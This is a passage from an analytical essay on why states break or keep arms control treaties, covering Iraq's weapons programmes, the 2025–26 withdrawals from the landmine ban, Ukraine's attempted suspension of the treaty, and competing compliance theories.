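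South Africa is an exception, because it broke the BWC, an equal treaty, but has complied with the NPT, an unequal one. While it was breaking the BWC, it built six nuclear bombs, which was legal because it had not yet joined the NPT. It dismantled them before joining in 1991 as a non-nuclear state. The NPT's unfair terms did not prevent this, but South Africa's reasons probably had little to do with the treaty. The wars on its borders were ending, and its white government was about to lose power.

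### Iraq and three sets of rules

Comparing weapons programs within one state, Iraq, removes some of these difficulties. In the 1980s, Saddam Hussein's government used chemical weapons and secretly worked on biological and nuclear ones, and it had a different legal obligation for each.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germs in war. Iran had joined it in 1929 and Iraq in 1931. Its terms were the same for every party, although many governments, including Iraq's, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. It set no penalties, and parties had broken it before. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s.

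Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, which is a weaker duty than the ban itself. Iraq had been a full party to the NPT since 1969, as one of the states the treaty forbids to have nuclear weapons.

Smithson recounts that Iraq began using chemical weapons in August 1983 to stop massed attacks by Iranian infantry. It started with tear gas and mustard gas and moved on to nerve agents. Because Iran had not used gas first, Iraq's right to retaliate did not apply. In March 1988 Iraqi forces also gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians.

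Other governments did very little in response, and most of them feared an Iranian victory more than they cared about the rule. UN experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent against Iranians in 1984, and in 1986 the Security Council named Iraq in a statement but imposed no sanctions. The United States publicly condemned the attacks in March 1984, restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq that November, and gave it intelligence on Iranian forces during the war. After Halabja the US Senate voted for sanctions, but the Reagan administration opposed them and they never became law. An international conference in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol without mentioning Iraq by name.

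Smithson reports that Saddam believed chemical weapons had won the war for Iraq, and that their apparent success helped revive the biological programme, which had made little progress in the 1970s. Interest grew after Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 and Iraqi leaders looked for another strategic weapon. Work restarted in 1983 and expanded under a five-year plan adopted in 1986.

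Iraq's biological programme was small, with about 500 staff by Smithson's estimate, compared with tens of thousands in the Soviet Union. A few people close to Saddam controlled it, chiefly his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran a security service and later the arms industry. The Ministry of Defence would have received the weapons but apparently did not supervise their development. Officials disguised the research as agricultural work and used civilian ministries as cover for imports. Western companies and scientific collections sold Iraq much of what it needed.

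Iraq hid its nuclear programme in a similar way. The Osirak reactor had been open to IAEA inspectors, but after Israel destroyed it, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear centre without discovering the weapons work nearby. Müller notes that the shock of discovering the secret programme after the 1991 war led the parties to overhaul the inspection system.

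The Gulf War ceasefire gave inspectors far greater powers than any of the three treaties did. They uncovered much of the nuclear programme within months, but the biological one took four years. The UN Special Commission, set up to disarm Iraq, traced suspicious imports and questioned officials until Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors forced that admission before Kamel defected to Jordan in August, although his defection is often credited with exposing the programme. After he defected, Iraq also acknowledged that it had put agents into weapons.

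In Smithson's account, based partly on captured Iraqi records, Saddam's motives mostly concerned enemies and power. He considered Iran his main opponent. He believed that Israel had every kind of unconventional weapon, and in 1981 he predicted that Baghdad would suffer chemical, nuclear and biological attack. In 1984 he told officers that threatening to use such a weapon could achieve more than using it. He also wanted to frighten opponents at home and to be remembered as a great Arab leader.

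Israel's nuclear weapons gave Iraq a real grievance about the distribution of power, and Saddam might have armed himself partly for that reason. But Iraq used its gas on Iranians and Kurds, who had no nuclear weapons. In the quotations Smithson selects, no one argues about whether the NPT was less binding than the Geneva Protocol. A wider search of the captured recordings might find such an argument, but Iraq's conduct gives little reason to expect one.

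Iraq behaved differently under the different rules, but fear of the consequences explains this better than the fairness of the rules does. It hid its nuclear work, which Israel had already bombed once and which inspectors could have reported. It repeatedly used gas on the battlefield, which it denied at first but admitted in 1988, when it had little reason to expect punishment. In early 1991 it had chemical and biological weapons ready but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had warned of severe retaliation. On 7 March, a week after the fighting with the coalition stopped, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin on Shi'ite rebels near Karbala, who had no means of retaliating.

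## Governments that left the landmine and cluster munition bans

Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb while it was a party to the NPT, and the Soviet Union developed germ weapons while it was a party to the BWC. When Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 that they might need anti-personnel landmines again, they instead notified the United Nations in writing and waited six months for their withdrawal from the landmine ban to take effect. Ukraine was already at war and had no lawful way to leave, so it tried to suspend the treaty.

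The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bars its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring mines that explode when a person steps on or near them. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans most bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which lie unexploded for years and then kill civilians. Both treaties impose the same ban on every party. Neither has a standing inspectorate, and governments report on their own compliance each year.

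### Who left and what reasons they gave

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention before any of the five left the landmine ban. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. It explained in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) that it had signed early, hoping every state in the region would follow. Russia had instead stayed out and used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Lithuania had never made, stockpiled or used the weapons. The other four had never joined the convention.

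On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban as well. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces, according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*. Finland separately decided to do the same. The withdrawals followed ordinary legislative procedure. In Estonia, for example, parliament passed the law on 4 June and the president signed it on 13 June.

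| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Main reason in its notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | mines would slow and deter an invasion |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia is an existential threat |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | no alternative can replace mines |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | readiness for a long, large-scale war |
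| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | enemies could exploit its restraint |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Lithuania made the fullest military case for withdrawing. It argued that mines would strengthen its other barriers against an invading army and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). It also promised to fence and mark minefields, record their locations and start clearing them once the fighting stopped. Estonia called its withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Finland's one-paragraph explanation does not mention Russia (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Poland praised the treaty but complained of a "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*,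 2025).

None of the five governments complained that the treaty treated its members unequally or had been negotiated improperly. They had also complied with its central requirements. Latvia reported in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that it had destroyed its last stockpiled mines in 2010, and Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines.

### The rule against leaving during a war

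The landmine and cluster munition conventions both allow withdrawal under Article 20. A government must explain its reasons to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and then wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Parties to the BWC and the CWC can leave on about three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered their supreme interests, and war does not delay their withdrawal.

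The wartime rule exists because a ban on a battlefield weapon is of little use if armies can abandon it when fighting begins. But the rule also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, because one that waits until an attack looks certain may still be a party when the war starts and then have to remain one until it ends. This may have hastened some of the withdrawals. None of the five governments gave it as a reason, but Estonia said it wanted the "broadest possible flexibility of action", and all five had watched Ukraine fight under the ban.

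### Production since the withdrawals

The five states have moved at different speeds to acquire mines. Leaving the convention would allow Finland to begin planning for the weapons' return, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reported that Finland intended to start training conscripts to use them in 2026. Lithuania's Defence Ministry had said it would wait until the withdrawal took effect before starting official talks on buying or making mines, LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported.

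Poland was consulting manufacturers by July 2026. Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, hopes to make millions of mines. In November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland both planned production on that scale.

The *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, does not list any of the five withdrawing countries among those where researchers found new mine use. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, along with armed groups in a dozen other countries. The survey recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links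 that total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals cannot have contributed much, since the first three took effect only in the last days of 2025.

The landmine ban lost five members and gained Lebanon, leaving it with 162. MAG, a demining charity, has asked the states that left to keep observing the ban voluntarily. Plans for millions of mines make that unlikely in wartime, but the mines could stay in storage during peacetime.

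### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine ratified the landmine ban in 2005. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw, but under Article 20 a withdrawal could not take effect until the war with Russia ended. Parliament then approved a suspension instead, with 299 votes, to last until Russia's aggression stopped, Bereziuk reported in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. Ukraine's one-sentence message to the other parties, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, and gave 17 July as the suspension's starting date.

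The Ottawa Convention does not mention suspension. Ukraine's draft law to suspend it relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025). That article lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change in the circumstances on which its consent depended. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine. The drafters argued that Ukraine had relied on this promise when it accepted the landmine ban and could not have foreseen a Russian invasion.

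Human Rights Watch replies that the parties promised to obey the ban "under any circumstances", a phrase taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and may not attach reservations. It adds that Ukraine knew it might one day fight a war, even if it did not expect this one, and that the treaty's drafters had that situation in mind. It also notes that, under Article 73, the Vienna Convention's rules do not cover how war between states affects treaties. This undermines Ukraine's chosen legal basis but does not by itself prove that suspension is illegal, since other international law still governs that question.

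Article 20 is more damaging to Ukraine's case. It prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the government is at war, but a suspension would free the government from the same duties during that time. If suspension were lawful, this rule would have almost no purpose. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, a legal commentary, adds that Russia's use of mines cannot excuse Ukraine either, because Russia never joined the treaty and so has not breached it.

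In October 2025 Switzerland announced a formal objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention, calling the suspension incompatible with international law (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 2025). At their annual meeting in December, the parties affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension and asked Ukraine to "further engage", but they imposed no penalty. Norwegian People's Aid argues in *States Parties Affirm* that accepting the suspension would have let governments set aside their obligations in wartime, when civilians most need protection. By August 2026 Ukraine had not sent a formal notice of withdrawal.

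In *Anti-Personnel Mines*, Mine Action Review accuses Ukraine of the most serious violations in the treaty's history for using, producing and stockpiling mines. It adds that Russia has used them on a far greater scale. The United States supplied some of Ukraine's mines. The Quaker lobby group FCNL notes in an issue brief (2022, since updated) that these transfers contradicted Washington's own 2022 policy. Supporters called the American mines safer because they are designed to self-destruct, but experts warn that the mechanism often fails.

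Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline under the Ottawa Convention for destroying its landmine stockpile, and it still had more than three million mines when Russia invaded in 2022. Human Rights Watch also documented rocket-delivered mines that year around the city of Izium, which Russian forces then held, and Ukraine said it would investigate. The suspension therefore gave a legal justification for conduct that had probably begun three years earlier. EMPR's *Ukraine Withdraws from Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* reports the Foreign Ministry's claim that Ukraine had faithfully kept its obligations since ratifying the treaty, but that claim overstates its compliance.

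### Rivals outside the treaty

Russia never joined either convention. The United States, China, India and Israel have also stayed outside the landmine ban, according to the American Society of International Law. Members have equal obligations, but an enemy that has refused to join has none under the treaties. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, centred his case for withdrawal on this imbalance, arguing against "unilateral restrictions on armaments that the adversary does not observe" (RBC-Ukraine, *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

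This is a real complaint about distributive fairness, much like the one Syria made about Israel. It cannot explain the withdrawals by itself, because Russia was already outside the treaty when all five states joined. Their estimate of the danger has changed since then. Dawn notes that Norway was the only European country bordering Russia that did not announce plans to leave. Norway said it was important to maintain the stigma on landmines, but its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the remote Arctic, so keeping the ban is less of a military disadvantage for Norway than it would be for Finland.

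Russian membership might not have kept the five states in either. They want mines to slow down a larger army, and could still want them if that army had none. South Korea destroyed its chemical weapons although North Korea had never joined the CWC, but it has refused to join the landmine ban because it relies on mines along the border between them. A weapon's usefulness seems to matter at least as much as whether the enemy has accepted the same rule.

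It is also harder to judge who has broken the law when a rival is outside the treaty. Ukraine never signed the cluster munitions convention, so it can use those weapons without breaching it, but its use of landmines violates the landmine treaty. Russia lays far more mines and violates neither treaty because it joined neither, although its indiscriminate use of mines breaks the general laws of war. The chemical weapons ban, however, binds both countries, so a Russian gas attack breaks a promise to Ukraine and every other member.

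### Two readings of the withdrawals

On one reading, security concerns outweighed the landmine ban's legitimacy. The five governments kept the rule for 13 to 22 years and abandoned it when they thought war had become more likely, although nobody had attacked them. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, said in a statement published by Mines Action Canada that such treaties exist to limit war, and that leaving as a conflict approached showed "remarkably bad faith". Hurd's account also supports this reading, since a government that had fully accepted the rule would not have reconsidered it when its circumstances changed.

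It is unclear how deeply these governments had accepted the rule. The Baltic states joined the ban around the time they joined NATO and the European Union, when keeping it seemed to require little sacrifice and good relations with the rest of Europe mattered a great deal. There is stronger evidence that Finland accepted the rule. It destroyed a large stock of mines that its army had planned to use, although it has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and stayed out of NATO until 2023.

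The other reading is that legitimacy still influenced the five governments, because they left openly and did not cheat. Estonia (2025) told the treaty's members that it had fully followed the withdrawal procedure, and Lithuania promised to leave in a "transparent and legal manner". Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) accepts the distinction, describing the five as legally withdrawing and Ukraine's suspension as unlawful. Other members knew in advance when the five would leave and could adjust their defence plans. There is no known sign that any of the five secretly rebuilt a stockpile while still a party.

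But these governments had little reason to cheat. Minefields deter an invader only if the invader knows about them. A democracy could hardly hide factories producing millions of mines or secretly train its conscripts to lay them. The five governments also risked little by leaving, since the treaty imposes no penalty for withdrawal and their main allies were sympathetic.

The Soviet Union, Syria and Russia could also have withdrawn from the treaties they broke, but no state has left the BWC or the CWC. Withdrawing publicly would have defeated the purpose of keeping the weapons secret and made an attack or a poisoning harder to deny. For Syria, leaving would also have revived the threat of American air strikes that had made it join. The difference between these three governments and the five democracies therefore reflects both what each wanted the weapons for and how much it respected the law.

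The evidence best supports the view that the five governments became less committed to the landmine ban under threat but still respected the procedure for leaving treaties. Ukraine's case is a harder test of that respect, because it was fighting for its survival and could not leave under the procedure until the war ended. It used mines anyway, but it also held a parliamentary vote, notified the UN and looked for a justification in treaty law. Its conduct fits that of a government that felt some obligation and overrode it in an emergency better than Soviet or Syrian conduct does, although its earlier failure to destroy its stockpile casts doubt on how committed it had been.

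## Competing explanations of the violations

Ukraine publicly defended its use of landmines, whereas the Soviet Union, Syria and Russia denied their violations. The cases also differ in how each state joined its treaty, what it had at stake and what it risked if others found out. The table lists only stakes that an informed observer could have seen beforehand, such as an approaching army.

| Case | How the state joined | What was at stake | How easily others could see it | What exposure cost | Denied or defended |
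|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: germ weapons | helped write the BWC | an advantage in a possible major war | very hard, with no inspectors | protests, then American and British pressure | denied it until 1992 |
| South Africa: germs and poisons | joined the BWC in 1975 | white minority rule | very hard | public hearings after the government had lost power | kept it secret |
| Iraq: gas, 1983–88 | joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 | the war with Iran and control of Kurdish areas | easy, and UN experts confirmed it | almost nothing | denied it, then defended it in 1988 |
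| Libya: hidden mustard agent | joined the CWC to repair relations with the West | a small reserve of weapons | hard, and inspectors missed it for seven years | nothing, because Gaddafi had already fallen | never admitted it |
| Syria: sarin and chlorine | joined the CWC to avoid air strikes | survival at first, quicker victories by 2018 | easy for attacks, hard for hidden stocks | two rounds of air strikes, later its OPCW vote | denied it |
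| Russia: poisonings | joined the CWC in 1997 | silencing individuals | fairly easy once laboratories had samples | expulsions and sanctions | denied it |
| Russia: gas in Ukraine | joined the CWC in 1997 | small gains on the battlefield | easy | a few more sanctions | denied it |
| United States: late destruction | helped negotiate the CWC | money and local safety | completely open | criticism, mainly from Iran | admitted the delay |
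| Ukraine: landmines | joined the landmine ban in 2005 | national survival | fairly easy | formal objections | defended it as a suspension |

### Whether the punishment outweighed the gain

In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists disagreed about why states mostly keep their treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that high compliance rates are misleading because governments choose which treaties to make. They compared governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise, they argued, prefer treaties that require little change, and such treaties need little enforcement.

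Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so deterring it takes heavier punishment. In their example, two countries would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without an agreement. If both agree to cut their tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

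In this model, punishment works if it hurts the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it. Downs and colleagues add that fairness and justice "must take a back seat" to getting this disincentive right. This remark concerns only the size of penalties. A penalty that matches the offence may be fair and still too small to deter. They do not test whether fair terms make a government less willing to cheat.

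The depth of a treaty, meaning how much it requires each party to change its behaviour, helps to explain the BWC's early history. Although the same ban applied to both countries, it required almost nothing of the United States, which had already given up germ weapons, while the Soviet Union had to close a programme that its leaders had just decided to expand.

Most of the violations fit the enforcement theory. The Soviet Union faced no inspectors and could veto an investigation. Iraq gassed Iranians for years with almost no consequences, but held back in 1991 against a coalition that threatened severe retaliation. Russia's use of tear gas is widely known and brings few penalties beyond those for the invasion itself. This case also supports the argument of Downs and colleagues that exposure alone does not stop a government when it gains enough from cheating. A gas grenade can drive soldiers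 out of a trench whether or not a laboratory later identifies the gas. Exposure was a greater threat to the Soviet programme because much of the weapons' value depended on surprise.

Their main example of cheating on arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the largest navies after the First World War. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, an Italian cruiser and a Japanese one were each 20 per cent larger than announced, and Japan systematically broke the rules. Resentment of unequal terms might explain Japan's conduct, since Japan had accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States, but it cannot explain the American carriers, because no party had better terms than the United States.

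The enforcement theory explains restraint less well. Hardly any party to the BWC faces inspection or likely punishment, yet only two are known for certain to have cheated. Downs and colleagues could answer that the others never wanted germ weapons, which is probably true of most of them. But Downs and colleagues concede that changes in ideas, technology and prices have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Such changes can alter what governments want, and the theory does not explain how.

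### Ambiguity, incapacity and delay

Downs and colleagues were responding to a more hopeful school, led by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to obey their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, but say the same of the opposite claim, that states obey only when it suits them.

Chayes and Chayes consider wilful treaty violation infrequent. They argue that governments follow rules routinely because they do not have time to reassess every commitment, that treaties reflect the interests of the states that spent years negotiating them, and that officials generally accept that law creates duties. They think states more often fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skill to comply, or because the required changes take time. They recommend better ways of settling disputes,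 practical help and more openness.

This explanation fits the American delay in destroying chemical weapons very well, and the other parties handled the delay much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. Libya's broken heating unit and the foreign money that helped Russia destroy its declared stockpile are also good examples.

Incapacity cannot excuse the secret programmes and the attacks, although it may excuse a government's failure to do something difficult, such as destroying thousands of tonnes of nerve agent. Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that every state, however limited its resources, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Every state can likewise refrain from gassing a town. Ambiguity also explains little here, since only the rule on tear gas is really unclear, and Russia has not tried to rely on that ambiguity.

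Their account of Soviet conduct was out of date when it appeared. They wrote that Washington's annual accusations of Soviet treaty violations were open to argument, except the one about a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. But the accusations also covered germ weapons, and Yeltsin had admitted to that programme a year before publication.

The Krasnoyarsk case does support one of their remedies, which is to keep asking a government for explanations until it has no innocent ones left. The radar stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty on missile defences required such stations to be on the edge of the country. Soviet officials said that it tracked objects in space, but after years of argument they acknowledged the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had also pressed them by tying progress on future arms agreements to the issue. Persistent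 questions achieved much less in Syria, whose chemicals were easier to hide than a huge radar.

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which serve their purpose even when the average driver goes a little too fast. They expect governments to demand stricter compliance with security treaties, but argue that these too can survive serious violations. They have been right about survival, since no state has left the BWC or the CWC. But survival is a low standard for a weapons ban, because a single large germ weapons programme could defeat the purpose of the BWC even if every other member complied.

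### The chemical weapons taboo

Neither side in that debate explains why governments treat gas as worse than high explosives. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the stigma grew out of laws, habits and accidents, and did not follow automatically from what the weapons do to people.

Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* traces some of those accidents. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned asphyxiating shells largely because nobody had yet made any and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and military gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public so much that demands for a ban revived. In 1925 diplomats could present the Geneva Protocol as merely repeating an old rule.

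Price and Tannenwald reject the view that armies avoided gas only because it was useless or because they feared retaliation. In the Second World War, the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of Pacific islands, although it would have been very effective there and Japan was in no position to threaten retaliation. They accept that fear of retaliation and lack of preparation also mattered in that war, but add that armies were unprepared partly because officers and politicians disliked gas.

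The taboo has not protected everyone equally, even when the treaty behind it imposed equal obligations. Price and Tannenwald connect the taboo with an idea of civilised conduct that European states applied mainly to one another. Italy justified its use of gas in the 1930s by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's conduct by telling critics that they lived on "a civilized continent".

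This account fits Iraq's attacks on the Kurds and perhaps Syria's attacks on people the government called terrorists. It does not fit the Salisbury poisoning, which Russian officers carried out in England. It explains Russia's conduct in Ukraine better if the stigma is weaker for tear gas than for nerve agents. It does little to explain the Soviet programme, because the taboo mainly concerns use, and the Soviet Union hid weapons that it never used in war.

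It is also hard to know what would count as evidence against the taboo. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that many commentators thought the international response to Syria had reinforced the taboo, even though the air strikes threatened after Ghouta never came and the Security Council could not agree on how to assign responsibility. Syria's later attacks make that judgement look premature.

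An article in The American Legion (2013) makes the more testable claim that a norm lasts only if someone upholds it after a violation. It argues that events would have gone very differently if President Obama had played down Syria's attacks as the Reagan administration had played down Iraq's. If so, the taboo depends partly on enforcement, which also helps explain why outsiders enforce this rule while ignoring many other ways of killing civilians. In a post for Duck of Minerva (2013), Price acknowledges that the taboo makes conventional weapons seem normal, but he still thinks it is worth upholding. He does not think that death by gas is necessarily worse than other deaths.

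### Threats from inside the country

Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University argues that researchers have concentrated on foreign enemies and neglected what he calls regime security. Authoritarian rulers also fear coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals, and may acquire or use chemical and biological weapons against them. Koblentz makes this argument in an article whose abstract appears in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013). Syria's attacks prompted the article, but its main cases are South Africa and Iraq. He describes such governments as lacking political legitimacy, meaning acceptance by their own people rather than the legitimacy of a treaty.

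His theory offers an answer to a question about Syria that Kosal (2019) raises in *Article Review 114*, her review of a study by Geoffrey Chapman, Hassan Elbahtimy and Susan Martin. They examined the 2013 attack on Ghouta and the use of chlorine in the Hama area in 2014. They found that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a strong foreign reaction, so other states were unlikely to want them. Kosal asks why, then, states had begun using them again. One of her suggestions is that a ruler may want to reinforce control and display a capability. She gives the example of North Korea's use of a nerve agent to murder Kim Jong-nam, its leader's estranged half-brother, at a Malaysian airport.

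The regime-security explanation best fits the violations by South Africa and Syria and the poisoning of Navalny. It explains only part of Iraq's conduct, because Saddam Hussein's forces gassed Iranian infantry before they gassed Kurds and Shi'ite rebels. It does not explain the Soviet programme, whose planners had foreign wars in mind, or the use of gas grenades in Ukraine.

Libya fits Koblentz's regime-security explanation least well. In 2011 Gaddafi had munitions filled with mustard agent and faced a rebellion that overthrew him, but there is no confirmed report that he used them. The munitions may have been unusable, or he may have feared that NATO, which was already bombing his forces, would respond even more strongly. If fear of NATO held him back, enforcement explains the case better than regime security does.

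In cases where Koblentz is right, equal treatment between states may have little to do with the decision to violate a ban. A government that fears a neighbour can take some comfort in the neighbour's acceptance of the same ban, but a government that fears its own population gets no such reassurance, because rebels and dissidents are not parties to the treaty and mostly have no such weapons to give up. Making the CWC fairer to Syria as a state would not have made Assad's opponents less dangerous to him.

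### What systematic studies have found

Researchers have seldom measured the effect of fairness in arms control. Druckman and Müller (2014), in *Introduction justice in security negotiations*, note that justice has long been central to political thought but has received less attention in research on international relations. In one of the few statistical studies, *Bargaining over Weapons*, Albin and Druckman (2014) compared ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations to see whether negotiators who followed principles of procedural and distributive justice got better results.

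Procedural fairness was strongly associated with effective negotiations between two parties, but not among many. Five negotiations, half of the bilateral cases, accounted for most of the association. In the multilateral talks, distributive fairness was associated with more substantial agreements. This result is more relevant to conventions with nearly 200 parties, and it suggests that sharing benefits and burdens fairly may matter more in such talks than giving everyone a hearing.

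It is unclear whether fairness makes negotiations succeed. Negotiators may instead treat each other fairly because they already want a deal. A sample of 20 is also too small to separate the effect of fairness from other influences, such as the balance of power or the kind of weapon.

The study also measured how well negotiations went, not whether governments later kept their promises. *Negotiating effectively*, Albin and Druckman's companion study of environmental talks, defines effectiveness by how much the parties agree on, how long they take and how comprehensive the result is. The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC and then broke it, so a successful negotiation does not guarantee compliance. Albin and Druckman came closer to the question of compliance in 2012, when they found that peace agreements lasted longer if their terms followed principles of equality. But agreements to end wars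 differ in many ways from bans on weapons.

Robert Hughes, who works on nuclear arms control at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, examined in a 2022 article how governments responded to breaches of the BWC, the CWC and the NPT. His cases ranged from South Korea's unreported nuclear experiments to Iraq's bomb programme. Other governments followed the treaty's enforcement steps when a breach was large, but consulted and cooperated with the offender when it was small, whatever the treaty prescribed. The violator's identity mattered in every case, and Hughes concludes that the Security Council's permanent members and their allies are essentially immune to punishment.

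Hughes chose a small number of cases rather than sampling them, so his pattern may not hold generally. His conclusion that allies provide immunity also seems too strong, and "slow and limited punishment" would be more accurate. Syria had Russia's protection but still lost its voting rights at the OPCW, and American missiles hit one of its air bases.

Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021) take a similar view of great powers in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*. They find that all three treaties have largely workable systems for dealing with violations, but that these systems struggle when members, particularly the great powers, are divided. They think success depends on what governments are willing to do, not on a treaty's type or structure. That is probably too dismissive of structure, since the OPCW could investigate Syria in 2018 only because no state has a veto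 there.

### When legitimacy tips the decision

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, helps to relate these explanations to one another. Suppose a government cheats when

G > p × C + L

G is what a government gains from cheating, p is the chance that it is exposed, and C is what it loses if exposed. L is the weight the government itself gives to obeying a rule it considers legitimate. If exposure is certain and L is zero, a government complies only when C is at least G, which is the condition that Downs and colleagues set for punishment. The numbers below are invented and have no real unit.

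| Situation | Gain | Chance × cost of exposure | If L is 0 | If L is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon of little use | 4 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | complies | complies |
| Useful weapon | 10 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | cheats | complies |
| Useful weapon, no inspectors | 10 | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 | cheats | cheats |
| Useful weapon, powerful protector | 10 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | cheats | cheats |
| Useful weapon, united response | 10 | 0.5 × 24 = 12 | complies | complies |
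| Weapon needed for survival | 40 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | cheats | cheats |

Legitimacy changes the decision in only one of the six situations. In general, it does so when the gain from a violation exceeds the expected harm from exposure by less than L. If the gain is smaller than the expected harm, fear of exposure is enough to prevent the violation. If the gain exceeds it by more than L, a sense of obligation is too weak to prevent the violation. The theory that fair rules restrain governments can therefore be true but apply only to a fairly narrow range of cases.

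Fairness might also change the other quantities. If a rival accepts the same ban and keeps it, a government gains less from having the weapon, so G falls. Tannenwald makes the related point that, in nuclear arms control, most countries increasingly accept that their own security depends on taking account of that of others. If other governments consider the rule legitimate, they may punish a violation more readily and raise C. Scientists who believe in the ban may report a secret programme and raise p. A government that does not respect a rule might therefore comply because other people respect it.

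A government that had fully accepted a rule in Hurd's sense would not make this calculation, though an extremely large L could represent its position. The formula is more useful for governments that feel some obligation but still consider using the weapon, as Ukraine seems to have done with landmines.

### Guessing the stakes afterwards

Such a formula is easy to misuse because outsiders usually see only whether a government cheated and have to estimate all four quantities. Someone who believes legitimacy is powerful can explain any violation by saying the gain must have been enormous, while a sceptic can explain the same violation by setting L at zero. Price and Tannenwald remark that almost any outcome can be given a rational explanation in retrospect, and Chayes and Chayes say much the same about the claim that states obey only when it is in their interest.

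A sceptic may make the same mistake about compliance, concluding that a weapon a government gave up was useless and that the treaty was therefore shallow. Price and Tannenwald criticise writers on the history of gas for inferring from its absence in battle that armies had no use for it. Military staffs at the time often thought gas was useful.

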